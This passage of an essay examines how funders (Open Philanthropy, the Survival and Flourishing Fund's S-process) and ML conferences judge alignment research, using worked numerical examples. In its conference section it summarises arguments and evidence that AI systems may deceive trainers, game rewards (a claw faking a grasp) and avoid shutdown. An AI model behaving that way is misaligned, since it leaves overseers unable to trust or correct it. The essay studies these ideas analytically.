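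Suppose the reasoner keeps paying 30 cents for contracts that pay $1 if some distant digit of pi is a 7. Only about one in ten will pay out, so a trader can sell them indefinitely at an average gain of 20 cents each. A logical inductor must prevent such exploitation, so its price has to fall towards 10 cents, even for digits it has no time to compute. Traders can also exploit prices that break the rules of logic. Preventing exploitation therefore requires both of the abilities that MIRI had struggled to combine, respecting logic and learning from patterns.

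Open Philanthropy had received a very positive review of this work from a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom the field regarded as outstanding. It had never found anyone with comparable credentials who was so excited about MIRI's technical research. It would not usually have made such a large grant because of one review, but this one strengthened a case that already included MIRI's long history and distinctive perspective. Open Philanthropy had made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large sum would look like a special endorsement.

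On balance, the advisers' opinions and arguments still left the funder sceptical that MIRI's research was valuable. It had become more confident only that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", which is the claim that matters to a hits-based funder. The reviewer was in effect a champion, an evaluator whose strong support can get a project funded even when others are unconvinced.

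This evidence is hard for outsiders to weigh because Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer or say how many people it had consulted. The more experts a funder asks, the more likely at least one will be enthusiastic, whatever the quality of the work.

The grant was also for general support, which left MIRI free to choose how to spend it. Karnofsky had recommended giving money with few conditions because grantees usually know more than their funders. In the same year, MIRI made its new engineering-heavy programme its main focus, and by 2020 Nate Soares considered that programme largely a failure. So praise for logical induction probably helped to fund different research. One failure doesn't discredit a funder that expected most of its bets to fail, but it does show that a grant can pay for work very different from what a reviewer praised.

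Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) reports a further $2,652,500 over two years, including money added in November 2019. The funder's view of the main arguments for and against MIRI had changed little, but this time it set the amount by combining the judgments of its Committee for Effective Altruism Support. The rise in funding after 2017 therefore didn't depend only on one enthusiast.

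Open Philanthropy recommended another $7,703,750 in 2020. Including the first $500,000, its general-support grants to MIRI totaled about $14.6 million over five years.

### How the S-process works

Open Philanthropy had to find its champion, whereas the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process (the "S" stands for simulation) gives every evaluator the chance to become one. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed the method, according to the fund's *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*. The details below come mainly from Zvi Mowshowitz's account of his experience as a recommender in 2021, and some have changed since.

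1. Tallinn chooses the recommenders. In 2021 he looked for a variety of perspectives, mixed new people with returning ones, and left part of the selection to chance.
2. Applicants usually need a Speculation Grant, a quick early payment that Tallinn's chosen "speculators" can approve. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one.
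3. Recommenders declare conflicts of interest. In 2021, those with a conflict could answer questions about an applicant but could not fund it.
4. For each applicant, every recommender enters the value of the first dollar, the largest useful sum, and how quickly the value of further dollars falls between the two. In 2021 they did the same for an option to keep the money for a later round.
5. They investigate applicants, meet several times and revise their figures. The software picks out disagreements worth discussing.
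6. Tallinn decides how much money each recommender will direct.
7. The software then takes turns on the recommenders' behalf. On each turn it gives $1,000 of one recommender's money to whichever applicant that person values most, taking account of what the applicant has already received.
8. Tallinn looks at the results and has the final say.

The seventh step removes the need for agreement. No recommender has to persuade the others, and not everyone has to study every application.

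### A worked example

Suppose Rao, the language-model researcher from the earlier invented example, and Lind, the logician, each have $100,000 to allocate. They are considering three projects, each of which can use up to two payments of $50,000. Detection would test ways to catch models that conceal their behaviour, Benchmarks would build standard tests, and Theory would study when a program can trust its successor. The table shows how much good each evaluator expects from the first and second payments, on a scale from 0 to 10.

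| Project | Rao | Lind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 8, then 6 | 5, then 3 | 6.5, then 4.5 |
| Benchmarks | 7, then 5 | 4, then 3 | 5.5, then 4 |
| Theory | 0, then 0 | 7, then 6 | 3.5, then 3 |

A funder who averages the scores assigns its four payments by the highest averages (6.5, 5.5, 4.5 and 4), so Detection and Benchmarks each get $100,000 and Theory gets nothing.

If Rao and Lind take turns, Rao gives the first payment to Detection, which scores 8, and Lind gives the next to Theory, which scores 7. Rao's best remaining option is then a first payment to Benchmarks, at 7, and Lind's is a second payment to Theory, at 6. Theory ends up with $100,000 and the other two projects get $50,000 each. The result is the same if Lind goes first.

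Averaging does more good in total than turn-taking by the evaluators' own scores, but that comparison only makes sense if a 7 from Lind means the same as a 7 from Rao. Mowshowitz saw no clear relation between one recommender's numbers and another's. If Lind multiplied every score by ten, averaging would choose Theory too, but the result of turn-taking wouldn't change. Turn-taking uses only the order in which each person ranks the next payments, so nobody gains by inflating all their scores.

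Recommenders can still gain by hiding their enthusiasm. If Lind's favourite were also Detection, Lind could pretend to dislike it, let Rao pay for it and save the money for Theory. Mowshowitz noticed that when several people liked the same applicant, whoever paid first had less left for their other priorities. He thought he and his colleagues had mostly resisted exploiting this.

### What the rule funded in 2024 and 2025

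The Survival and Flourishing Fund says its method generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund over projects that every recommender is excited to fund. Its 2025 list fits that description, since 30 of the 88 awards got all their money from one source, either one of the three tracks or the simulated average recommender. However, a track contains three or six people, so some of these projects may have had several supporters. Others may have had supporters elsewhere who didn't contribute because they saw that someone else was already paying.

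The simulated average recommender gave nothing to 57 of the 88. It had only $3.58 million to spend, about a tenth of the total budget, so this isn't a clean test of how averaging would have allocated the whole amount.

The Freedom Track, whose recommenders look especially for ways to prevent concentrations of power, supplied $1,561,000 of MIRI's $1,607,000. The Main Track supplied the remaining $46,000, and the other two sources gave nothing. Most of the award was a promise to match outside donations dollar for dollar, so MIRI had to raise money from other donors to collect that part. By then MIRI was working on communications and governance, so the award was no longer a judgment of agent foundations research.

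Some of the other awards did support theoretical research. The Agent Foundations Field Network received two, totalling $244,000. John Wentworth, who had argued that people can't buy expertise they can't recognise, received $258,000 for research.

The Eisenstat Research Program, funded partly through MIRI, is the best example of how a champion might help. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), it received $103,000 that year, all from the Freedom Track. A year later it received $593,000, including substantial sums from the Freedom Track, the Main Track and the average recommender. Early support from a few people may have kept the work going until others saw its value. But the 2025 round was also nearly twice as large, and the publicly named Main Track recommenders were all new, so the increase may simply reflect a larger budget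 and more sympathetic recommenders.

### What a recommender has criticised

Mowshowitz admired his fellow recommenders but had many complaints about the 2021 process, which distributed $9.6 million. His most basic complaint was that they had too little time, and some applicants received six- or seven-figure grants with "remarkably little backing those decisions up". The problem persisted in later rounds. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) wrote that he had worked well beyond the required hours and still could not seriously investigate every exciting application.

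With so little time, recommenders relied on reputation and personal acquaintance. Applicants did better if they knew insiders and could tell a familiar story about how their work would do good. This puts research based on an unusual framework at a serious disadvantage. Under the S-process, such applicants don't have to convince everyone, but they still need one person to take the time to understand their work.

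The curves also rewarded large requests. In the software's default curve, the value of each further dollar fell steadily, reaching zero at the largest useful sum. If a recommender stops funding when the next dollar is worth half as much as the first, an applicant who can use $200,000 gets $100,000, while one who makes a plausible case for $400,000 gets $200,000, even if both plan the same work. Recommenders could bend the curve to compensate, but Mowshowitz thought they had not fully done so.

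Mowshowitz worried more about harm. The software treated a recommender who thought a project was useless the same as one who thought it was dangerous. Lind could still fund Theory even if Rao believed it would make AI less safe. Mowshowitz suggested letting people enter negative values that everyone could see. Recommenders' ability to persuade each other gave some protection, and several applicants lost their support after other recommenders called them harmful. But persistent critics can also persuade a supporter to abandon a good project.

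At first, recommenders in 2021 could keep any grant they objected to off the public list. They unanimously gave up this right because they valued openness and did not want silence to look like approval. The fund now puts an asterisk beside a grant for each recommender who publicly disowns it, up to two. One 2025 grant with two asterisks was for $667,000.

Despite his criticisms, Mowshowitz still takes part in the S-process and now recommends it to others. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised a new platform that uses the S-process to coordinate many donors, with about $20 million expected in its first round. He agreed with the platform's founder, Habryka, that the method is imperfect but good enough for people to take part honestly. Mowshowitz has a stake in the platform's success because he is one of its evaluators, who earn 2% of the money they direct. The fee also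 gives evaluators a reason to recommend grants when they might otherwise have advised donors to keep their money.

### How many poor projects a champion can let in

A funder that needs only one enthusiastic evaluator to support a proposal will miss few good projects, but it will also fund more bad ones. Suppose 100 proposals arrive, five excellent and 95 poor, and twelve evaluators read them all independently. Each evaluator has a 30% chance of becoming excited about an excellent proposal and a 5% chance for a poor one. The table shows how many proposals a funder would support on average under three rules.

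| Support needed | Excellent proposals funded (of 5) | Poor proposals funded (of 95) |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 4.9 | 43.7 |
| Two evaluators | 4.6 | 11.2 |
| Seven evaluators, a majority | 0.2 | Almost 0 |

A majority rule rejects nearly all proposals, including the excellent ones, because most evaluators don't recognise their quality. Funding any proposal with one champion supports almost all the excellent ones, but about nine in ten grants go to poor ones. Requiring two champions removes three-quarters of the poor projects and hardly any good ones.

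These numbers hold only if the evaluators make independent mistakes. If all twelve share a framework that keeps them from seeing an agenda's value, none of them will champion its proposals, and adding more people like them won't help. If they all overrate a fashionable idea, proposals based on it will pass even under majority rule. The rule therefore matters less than who the evaluators are, which makes Tallinn's preference for varied perspectives an important part of the S-process.

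The best rule also depends on how much harm a failure could do. Poor mathematics mostly wastes the grant and some people's time, so a funder can accept many failures for each success. If a project might speed up the development of dangerous AI, funding it on one champion's mistaken judgment could do real damage, and the funder has good reason to listen to the objectors.

A golden ticket is a simpler way to give champions power while limiting their mistakes. Each evaluator gets one and can use it to fund a single proposal, whatever the others think. Twelve evaluators could then fund at most twelve of the 100 proposals this way, and each would have a reason to save the ticket for the proposal they would most regret losing. The recommenders' budgets in the S-process work similarly, but let one person back several projects.

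In a partial lottery, evaluators remove the weakest proposals and a random draw decides among the rest, so no proposal needs a champion. This avoids ranking proposals that may be impossible to rank, and prevents favouritism in the final choice. But mismatched judgments can still wrongly exclude proposals before the draw. A funder that admitted only papers scoring 5 or more would have excluded the invented paper about successor programs, because Rao first gave it a 3 and raised the score only after reconsidering. The draw also makes no use of what the best-informed evaluator knows about the remaining proposals, so a lottery makes most sense when evaluators can recognise bad work but can't tell which of the rest is best.

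### One grantmaker or many

Funders can also spread their money across agendas without adopting a special voting rule. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project does this, with an average of roughly £450,000 per project. A funder with a portfolio like this doesn't have to decide which framework is correct, but it still has to choose which kinds of research to include. Proposals from an agenda it leaves out won't be funded, however good they are.

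Coefficient Giving still works much as Karnofsky wanted in 2016, since each grant depends mainly on one well-informed grantmaker. This helps applicants with unusual ideas when their grantmaker sees the point, but if the grantmaker doesn't share or understand their framework, they may have no one else there to turn to. They may also struggle to replace the money elsewhere, because Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder in the field.

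Karnofsky preferred having many individuals pursue ideas that excite them to having everybody first agree on what to pursue. A single funder that leaves decisions to its most knowledgeable staff only partly achieves this, because it also chooses the staff. The Survival and Flourishing Fund comes closer, because up to twelve recommenders in each round can say yes independently. It also changes its recommenders between rounds, so a rejected applicant who reapplies will probably have different readers.

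Even so, independent champions don't guarantee much variety. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money that year went to AI. For 2026 the fund planned to distribute $20–40 million, and added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Each round has its own recommenders, who the fund hopes will support work that earlier rounds may have overlooked. To get an agenda considered, a funder may need to reserve money for it or appoint someone who already takes it seriously.

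### Favouritism

A funder that lets a few enthusiasts decide will inevitably give money to some of their friends. Karnofsky, who lived with friends who shared his interest in effective giving, acknowledged this. He said that banning advice or applications from friends would exclude some of the people whose opinions he valued most. He also thought that avoiding every grant popular with friends and unpopular with outsiders would mean missing some of the best opportunities.

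He proposed several safeguards, including disclosing relationships to the decision-makers, looking for the best counterarguments and consulting staff with no personal connection to the applicant. These help with deliberate favouritism. They help less with the more ordinary problem of people finding a framework convincing partly because their friends do, since the colleagues they consult may belong to the same circle.

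The Survival and Flourishing Fund also faces conflicts of interest among its recommenders. Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, both of MIRI, were Main Track recommenders in the 2025 round that awarded MIRI $1.6 million. Nearly all of that money came from the Freedom Track, on which neither of them served, so the figures are not evidence that they funded their own organisation. But they were part of the same process as the recommenders who did. In a field with so few experts, a funder that excluded everyone with such ties would lose many of the people best able to understand the applications.

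### Accountability

Grantmakers can use hits-based giving to excuse almost any failure. If they expected nine out of ten grants to achieve nothing, a failed grant is weak evidence about their judgment. A grantmaker whose grants each had an independent 10% chance of success would still have about a 12% chance of seeing 20 out of 20 fail, so only a long record can separate good grantmakers from bad ones.

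Someone would also have to keep a record of which grants succeeded. *How many hits does hits based giving get*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed a study of how often hits-based giving succeeds. Such a study is easier for a new crop or a contraceptive than for alignment research, because people with different frameworks disagree about what counts as a success. Some readers consider logical induction a major advance, while others might ask which AI system it has made safer.

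Karnofsky wanted Open Philanthropy to publish the main considerations, assumptions and process behind each grant so that readers could work out what would change their minds, though he didn't expect it to persuade the public that each grant was right. The 2016 and 2017 accounts of the MIRI grants largely included this information. The 2019 account explains far less, because combined judgments don't come with a single line of reasoning. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes how much each track gave and lets recommenders share their own figures, but its list of awards gives no reasons. Three of its twelve recommenders in 2025 were anonymous.

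Gregory Lewis criticized MIRI by arguing that a good case for trying many approaches does not justify funding one that is badly carried out. A champion can answer this objection when the other evaluators doubt that the research is relevant, because nobody has proven expertise in judging relevance, but it is harder to answer when they find a mistake. Enthusiasm for MIRI's agenda would not have closed the gaps in the delayed-feedback proof. A funder can ask a specialist to check for such gaps before letting a champion decide whether the problem is worth solving.

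## How machine-learning conferences review conceptual alignment papers

At conferences, an area chair can champion a paper after the reviewers have turned against it, and can also block one the reviewers liked. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes both.

Rejections of conceptual papers, meaning those whose main contribution is a definition, distinction or argument, are hard to interpret. A reviewer may have wanted an experiment that the paper's question didn't call for, the argument may be bad, or the authors may have been unlucky with their reviewers.

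### Where a paper without experiments loses marks

For 2026, NeurIPS asks authors to give each submission one of five labels: general, theory, use-inspired, concept and feasibility, or negative results. All reviewers fill in the same form, but they are supposed to interpret its criteria according to the label. Nobody can change the label after submission. The organisers expect most papers to use the general label.

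The theory label addresses Rao's complaint that the invented paper on successor programs had no experiments. NeurIPS now tells reviewers that a theory paper "shouldn't be penalized for lacking experiments", and it counts a good new definition as a contribution. A reviewer who followed these instructions would have started much closer to Rao's second score of 7.

The label doesn't prevent every mismatch between a paper and its reviewers. In its 2026 guidelines, NeurIPS asks reviewers to weigh a theory paper's assumptions against the novelty of the result and the norms of the existing literature. This is harder when people disagree about which literature the paper belongs to. In 2016, a reviewer of MIRI's delayed-feedback paper found it odd to assume unlimited computing power. That was a reasonable reaction from someone used to online learning, but the assumption is normal in research on ideal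 reasoners, which was MIRI's subject. Under the 2026 guidelines, each side could defend its view by citing the norms of its own literature.

An argument without a theorem fits better under NeurIPS's "concept and feasibility" category, which is for ideas too large to validate in a single paper. Reviewers may accept conceptual arguments as support, alongside analysis and experiments, but the idea has to be highly novel and have the potential to change how people in the field think or work. NeurIPS also expects evaluations that point to the idea's wider importance, so submitting without any is risky.

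A paper that draws a useful distinction to clear up a modest confusion doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. It isn't ambitious enough for concept and feasibility, and it has no theorem to prove. As a general paper, it competes with papers that report results.

Under the new NeurIPS guidelines, negative results must be surprising to readers as well as correct. MIRI's coin game would otherwise be a natural candidate, but one reviewer in 2016 called its result trivial, which could now be a legitimate reason to reject it.

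ICML has no such labels in its main track. Its reviewers rate soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4, then recommend a decision on a scale from 1 to 6. Under the soundness instructions, theoretical analysis counts as support for a claim, and reviewers are supposed to judge soundness separately from impact, much as Open Philanthropy separated technical merit from relevance.

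The overall scale is less favorable to conceptual papers. A 6 requires "strong evaluation" and a 5 requires "good-to-excellent evaluation". ICML lists limited evaluation as an example of a weakness that keeps a paper at 4, and weak evaluation as one reason for a 2. A patient reviewer could count testing a definition against difficult cases as evaluation, but one with several more papers to read will probably take the word to mean experiments. A conceptual paper could therefore earn full marks on all four separate criteria and still not clearly qualify for more than a 4.

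ICML also asks reviewers how confident they are. A confidence of 2 out of 5 means that the reviewer quite likely failed to understand central parts of the paper. A low score warns the area chair about confusion, but a mismatched reviewer may not be confused. Rao, who was right that the paper had no experiments, could have reported high confidence. Reviewers are also asked to pose questions whose answers might change their minds, and to explain how. This is a better safeguard because it gives authors a chance to correct the reviewer's standard before the decision.

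ICLR tells its 2026 reviewers to consider what a paper is trying to do, because different aims call for different standards. Reviewers must first identify the specific problem the paper tackles. ICLR also says they should not reject a paper only because it fails to beat existing systems. A reviewer who followed this guidance would rarely judge a paper by the wrong standards.

The two sample reviews in the same guide are narrower in scope, since both concern new learning algorithms. The favourable reviewer wants more performance graphs and a comparison of running times. The unfavourable one asks eleven questions about missing experimental details. New reviewers can learn a lot about judging methods from these examples, but neither review shows them how to assess a definition.

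In the unfavourable review, the reviewer complains that the paper never clearly shows that its problem exists, and dismisses a work it cites because ICLR had rejected that work's conference version. This is fair for a paper on a learning algorithm, since an experiment could have shown the problem. Alignment researchers would find the complaint especially hard to answer when they write about the goals of an AI that nobody has built, because they can't run such an experiment and many of the works they would cite have never been peer reviewed.

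### One paper, two verdicts

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that if developers train artificial general intelligence much as they train today's most capable models, it could learn to deceive its trainers for higher reward, acquire goals that generalize beyond its training, and seek power to achieve them.

The argument was supported with evidence from weaker systems. In one case, people trained a simulated claw to grasp a ball, but it learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to hold the ball. In another, a language model that had learned to follow instructions in English also followed them in French, which suggests that it had learned something more general than its training required.

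The paper appeared online in August 2022, and ICML rejected it in 2023. *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper*, a hostile forum thread, quotes Ngo's account of the rejection. According to Ngo, ICML said that it allowed position papers but that this one's key concerns were too "speculative", and called the paper "unpublishable" without more "objectively established technical work". The reviewers had reportedly liked the paper, but the chair vetoed it.

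Ngo had a stake in the decision and quoted only fragments of it. If the fragments are representative, the chair made two objections that should be considered separately.

The demand for established technical work looks mismatched to the paper, because the authors wanted to know what to expect from a system that doesn't exist, and nobody can run an experiment on such a system. ICML's criteria at the time, also quoted in the thread, let reviewers judge results on whether the authors had objectively established them "and/or" on their potential impact. The chair seems to have insisted on the first, though the criteria allowed reviewers to use the second alone. The objection would still be fair if the chair only wanted stronger evidence from existing systems.

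"Too speculative" may mean that the paper is about the future, which is simply its subject, or that its claims go further than its evidence, which would be a fair criticism by the paper's own standard. A model that follows instructions in French is still very far from one whose ambitions threaten civilisation. The paper also compares AI with humans, who evolved to want the approval of a small group and now sometimes seek it from the whole world, but humans are a single case. A reader could fully accept the paper's question and still find this part of the answer thinly supported.

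The person who started the forum thread objected more simply that the paper was neither theoretical nor empirical, so it could not meet ICML's criteria. This assumes that every contribution to machine learning is either a theorem or an experiment. Much of the rest of the post discusses the origins of the ideas, which the poster compares to religious myths. Those origins don't show whether the argument works. One commenter was more worried that the reviewers might have understood the paper and approved of it.

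ICLR accepted Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) for its 2024 conference. In the abstract, they still call it a position paper and describe the AGI systems they discuss as hypothetical, so they didn't get it accepted by hiding what kind of paper it was. They had posted a revised version in September 2023. Its file was only about 5% larger than the February version's, so the changes may have been modest, but some could still have been important.

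The second conference may have accepted the paper because the revision was better, because the subject seemed less far-fetched after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, or because the paper happened to get a more sympathetic chair. A paper with an even chance at each of two conferences would be rejected by the first and accepted by the second one time in four. At a 27% chance of acceptance, this would still happen one time in five. The different decisions therefore don't by themselves show that one conference was prejudiced and the other fair.

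### What a theorem changes

Two years earlier, NeurIPS had accepted another paper about power-seeking and chosen it as a spotlight, but that paper contained theorems about power-seeking and their proofs.

Suppose an agent can turn left, where somebody permanently shuts it down, or right, towards a junction that leads to three other final states. If the four final states have random values, the best one will be on the right three times out of four. An agent that cares about its long-run average reward will therefore turn right for most possible goals, even if none of those goals includes survival. The paper proves a general version of this result for environments with certain symmetries.

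The theorems cover much less than the worry about real AI. They describe optimal behaviour across a wide range of goals, but developers don't pick goals at random or produce perfect agents. A critic within the alignment community asked for a simple description of the environments the main result applied to, and warned against citing it as a formal proof of a core argument about AI risk. A co-author replied that the theory already explained the environments he had built it to explain. The critic's objections were fair, because they tested the theorems against the use that people wanted to make of them. A later NeurIPS paper extended the reasoning to many decision procedures that are not optimal.

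Reviewers could check the theorems whatever their views about AGI. A sceptic could verify the proofs and find them interesting while ignoring what they implied for real systems. Reviewers couldn't do this with the paper by Ngo and colleagues, because it was about the implications for real systems. The two cases differ in too many other ways to show how much this mattered, but they suggest why alignment researchers might want to add a theorem even when it captures only part of their concern.

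### Asking reviewers about the argument itself

Reviewers can judge a conceptual argument directly if asked to. *Alignment report reviewer questions* is a form for reviewers of a long report on whether power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe before 2070. The first question is whether the report's aims make sense. Reviewers then summarize the key argument and identify the reasoning they found most informative. One reviewer found the project sensible and restated the argument in several stages, redefining some terms, which showed the author what the reviewer had understood.

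Another reviewer of the report objected that such arguments tend to assume that one AI will suddenly be far ahead of everything else. The author replied that this is different from claiming that misaligned systems will gain power over humans without any single one dominating. The reviewer may have been objecting to a claim the report didn't need, and a short exchange can reveal this kind of mistake.

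Conference authors have a similar chance to reply to reviewers, but less space. ICML allows a reply and one follow-up, each up to 5,000 characters, and authors may have to answer several reviewers who misunderstood different things.

### What researchers choose to submit

In *What are good alignment conference papers?*, adamShimi (2021) asked other alignment researchers for examples from leading conferences. He said he regularly debated whether alignment researchers should publish more there, and he wanted data.

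He received one answer, from a researcher posting as Dan H, who listed 14 of his own safety papers, two of them still awaiting a decision. They dealt with measurable problems such as recognising unusual inputs, staying accurate when the data change, and testing what language models know. All were methods, benchmarks, datasets or studies of performance. Dan H said he had chosen deep learning partly because more researchers worked on it, which made it a better place to build a safety community.

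One person's list can't show how conferences treat conceptual papers, but it does illustrate a problem with counting acceptances to find out. Researchers who want to reach a conference audience may choose questions that suit it, while those with conceptual work may publish on a forum instead of submitting it. If only the most confident conceptual authors submit, their acceptance rate could be high even if reviewers are biased against conceptual work.

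### How much could be chance

Two committees that judge the same papers often disagree, and an invented conference shows why this matters for a single rejected paper.

Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers. Any committee would accept the best 100 and reject the worst 500, while each of the other 400 has a 37.5% chance of acceptance, depending on who reads it. The conference accepts 250 papers, or 25%. A second committee judging the same 1,000 papers would reject about 94 of those 250, or 38%, even though nobody on either committee was biased and both agreed on 600 papers.

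An author in the middle group has a 24% chance of three rejections in a row, and would find it hard to tell that bad luck from hostility.

Conferences have also grown so much that their organisers struggle to find suitable reviewers. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. That year it needed 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs, and each area chair handled about 13 papers on average. NeurIPS admits that it therefore relies on less experienced people, and that the existing reviewers may not be qualified to judge new topics. It also gave less weight to reviewers' own requests for papers, because some people had been colluding to review each other's work. Relying more on automatic matching probably introduced other errors.

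This sort of noise affects papers on unfamiliar agendas more than papers on popular topics. A paper on a popular type of neural network has thousands of potential reviewers, so the matching system can make a poor choice and still find someone who knows the subject. A paper on an unfamiliar agenda may have only a handful, which increases both the random variation in its reviews and the risk of mismatch. Because these two problems share a cause, they are difficult to separate in practice.

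ICLR's 2026 conference had 18,054 reviewers, who wrote 76,139 reviews, an average of just over four each. Partway through the discussion period, someone released the identities of many authors, reviewers and area chairs, and reviewers then reported threats and pressure to change their scores. ICLR restored every score to its value before authors replied and gave the papers to new area chairs, who had to estimate how the discussions would have ended.

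This may have made little difference for an ordinary paper. ICLR found that the overall relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that in earlier years. But an unusual paper depends more on the reply, because it is the main chance to explain that a reviewer has used the wrong standard. If a reviewer had understood the explanation and raised the score, the increase was lost. The new area chair could read the discussion but had to decide how much weight to give it.

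Even in a normal year, a reviewer who raises a score after the authors reply hasn't necessarily changed their mind. NeurIPS noticed in 2025 that some reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument with authors, then stayed silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair. A search of public reviews for corrected misunderstandings will also turn up some of these cases.

The area chair can also raise a new objection. In 2025, some NeurIPS authors asked why they couldn't respond when chairs raised issues that no reviewer had mentioned. The organisers said that allowing this fairly would add weeks to the schedule. The chairs said they asked for convincing evidence before rejecting highly rated papers. A late objection may be sound, but if it doesn't fit the paper, the authors have no chance to explain why.

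### Position-paper tracks

Since 2024, ICML has had a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view. Reviewers judge them by different criteria from ordinary research papers. If the track had existed a year earlier, Ngo and colleagues could have submitted their paper there.

In its 2026 call, ICML says position papers should argue for what people ought to do, whereas the main track is for advances already made. Reviewers judge whether the position is important, well supported and likely to start a useful discussion. On the review form, ICML instructs them not to comment on whether they agree. Authors must state the position in the title, answer at least one credible opposing view and explain what should happen next.

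These rules suit many alignment arguments. ICML lists an argument for or against a research priority as one kind of acceptable position, so researchers could use the track to defend agent foundations. A reviewer who expected the agenda to fail could still give the paper a high score. Relevance still counts, because reviewers must rate how well the authors show that their position matters. But reviewers should judge the authors' case without relying on their own forecasts.

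ICML also requires a position to be non-obvious, falsifiable and defensible against credible alternatives. Claims about future AI may be hard to falsify. For example, someone defending the claim "Training will produce power-seeking systems eventually" can always say it needs more time. Authors can avoid this problem by predicting what weaker systems will do first if the claim is true, or by stating what result would make them abandon it. Doing so would probably improve many alignment papers.

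The position paper track is less useful for conceptual papers that don't recommend anything. Suppose a paper only defines deception in a way that applies to neural networks. ICML directs technical research that advocates no position to the main track, where the paper's lack of evaluation may count against it. The researcher could add "researchers should adopt this definition" to the title, but ICML discourages submitting technical papers with only a minor persuasive element to the position paper track.

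NeurIPS tried its own position track in 2025. *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* (Engelhardt and Gorman, 2025) reported 657 submissions, of which the organisers rejected 140 without review. Some had unclear arguments or titles that didn't express them. Others were "semi-technical" papers, which typically introduced a new method and used benchmark results to argue that everyone should adopt it. The organisers thought technical reviewers should judge those.

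After withdrawals and these early rejections, 496 papers remained, and NeurIPS (2025) accepted 40. The table compares this acceptance rate with those of the main tracks and shows how much it depends on which papers one counts.

| Conference and track | Papers counted | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025, main track | 21,575 submitted | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| NeurIPS 2025, position track | 496 fully considered | 40 | 8.1% |
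| NeurIPS 2025, position track | 657 submitted | 40 | 6.1% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 submitted | 5,355 | 27.4% |
| ICLR 2026 | 13,763 given a decision | 5,355 | 38.9% |

NeurIPS deliberately accepted few papers to its position track so that it could give each author more publicity and help with communication. It told authors that many papers with high scores had been rejected, and it recommended a higher acceptance rate in future. The low rate therefore isn't evidence that reviewers disliked arguments.

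NeurIPS passed over some excellent submissions because they needed specialised expertise that might limit a broader discussion. A technical alignment paper, such as one on logical uncertainty, could easily be rejected for the same reason. A conference can reasonably favour papers that many people will want to discuss, but a rejection on those grounds is little evidence of a weak argument.

NeurIPS also replaced authors' replies with a survey, partly because of research suggesting that replies can introduce bias and expose reviewers to bullying. Authors could use the survey, which the organisers read, to say how they would revise their papers. There was a separate procedure for complaints about reviewers' conduct. But authors could no longer debate a misunderstanding directly with the reviewer, which is a serious loss for papers based on unfamiliar assumptions. The organisers also had trouble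 finding enough reviewers, partly because people were unsure what the new format required.

Papers about AI safety have done well in ICML's position-paper track. A paper by Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty arguing that AI safety should prioritise the future of work was chosen for a talk in 2025 (dblp, *42nd ICML 2025*, 2025). In 2026, Ball and Hackemann won an outstanding-paper award for *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026). They examined techniques for selecting training data, learning from people's preferences and filtering a model's output, and argued that governments could use them for censorship.

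These successes show that reviewers will reward an argument about alignment without requiring a new method. But both papers concern social harms that a reader can recognise without accepting a theory of how AGI would behave. Their success does not show how the track's reviewers would treat an argument like Ngo's, or a defence of a mathematical agenda that most machine-learning researchers have never studied.

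### What would show a bias

A few cases can't establish a rate of bias, and even a complete record of 20 conceptual papers would be too small. If unbiased reviewers accepted 25% of such papers on average, they would still accept three or fewer of the 20 about 23% of the time. If bias cut the acceptance rate to 15%, a study would need roughly 250 conceptual papers and 250 comparable papers of other kinds to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test.

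The main difficulty in comparing acceptance rates is finding papers of comparable quality. If conceptual papers have a lower acceptance rate, they may simply be worse on average. NeurIPS could help by publishing acceptance rates for each of its new labels, but authors choose the labels themselves and may submit their weaker papers under the labels they expect to get easier reviews.

An experiment could come closer to an answer. Organisers would take a mix of conceptual and experimental papers and give each one to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers. One group would use the ordinary form. The other would first read a short statement of the question the authors wanted to answer, and would judge the paper against it. If the statement raised scores much more for sound conceptual papers than for experimental ones, mismatched standards would be a good explanation. Specialists who hadn't seen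 the scores would also have to check the arguments for errors, in case the statement made reviewers more lenient towards bad papers.

Researchers could learn from existing reviews, but they would need to include reviews of rejected papers. ICML automatically publishes reviews of accepted papers and publishes reviews of rejected papers only if the authors agree. An author who believes a reviewer misunderstood the paper is probably more willing to agree than one whose reviewer found a fatal error in a proof.

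## Whether reviewers closer to the work judge it better

People who trust outside experts and people who think outsiders apply the wrong standard disagree about what insiders' judgments show. Nate Soares thought insiders can see value that newcomers miss, while Gregory Lewis took the doubts of sympathetic insiders as a sign of weak research. Their disagreement depends partly on whether insiders understand the work better or just favor work like their own. The best evidence comes from medicine and neuroscience, where funders and journals review enough work for researchers to test this.

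### Three effects of closeness

Intellectual distance is how far a reviewer's own field lies from the work under review. Closeness can affect a reviewer's scores in three ways. Better information helps the reviewer tell strong work from weak. Favour towards the reviewer's own school raises the scores of all its work, good or bad. Severity lowers the scores of everything the reviewer knows well, because they notice more faults or expect more.

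Suppose a distant reviewer gives a strong proposal a 6 and a weak one a 5. The table shows how a close reviewer might score the same proposals.

| What closeness adds | Strong proposal | Weak proposal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
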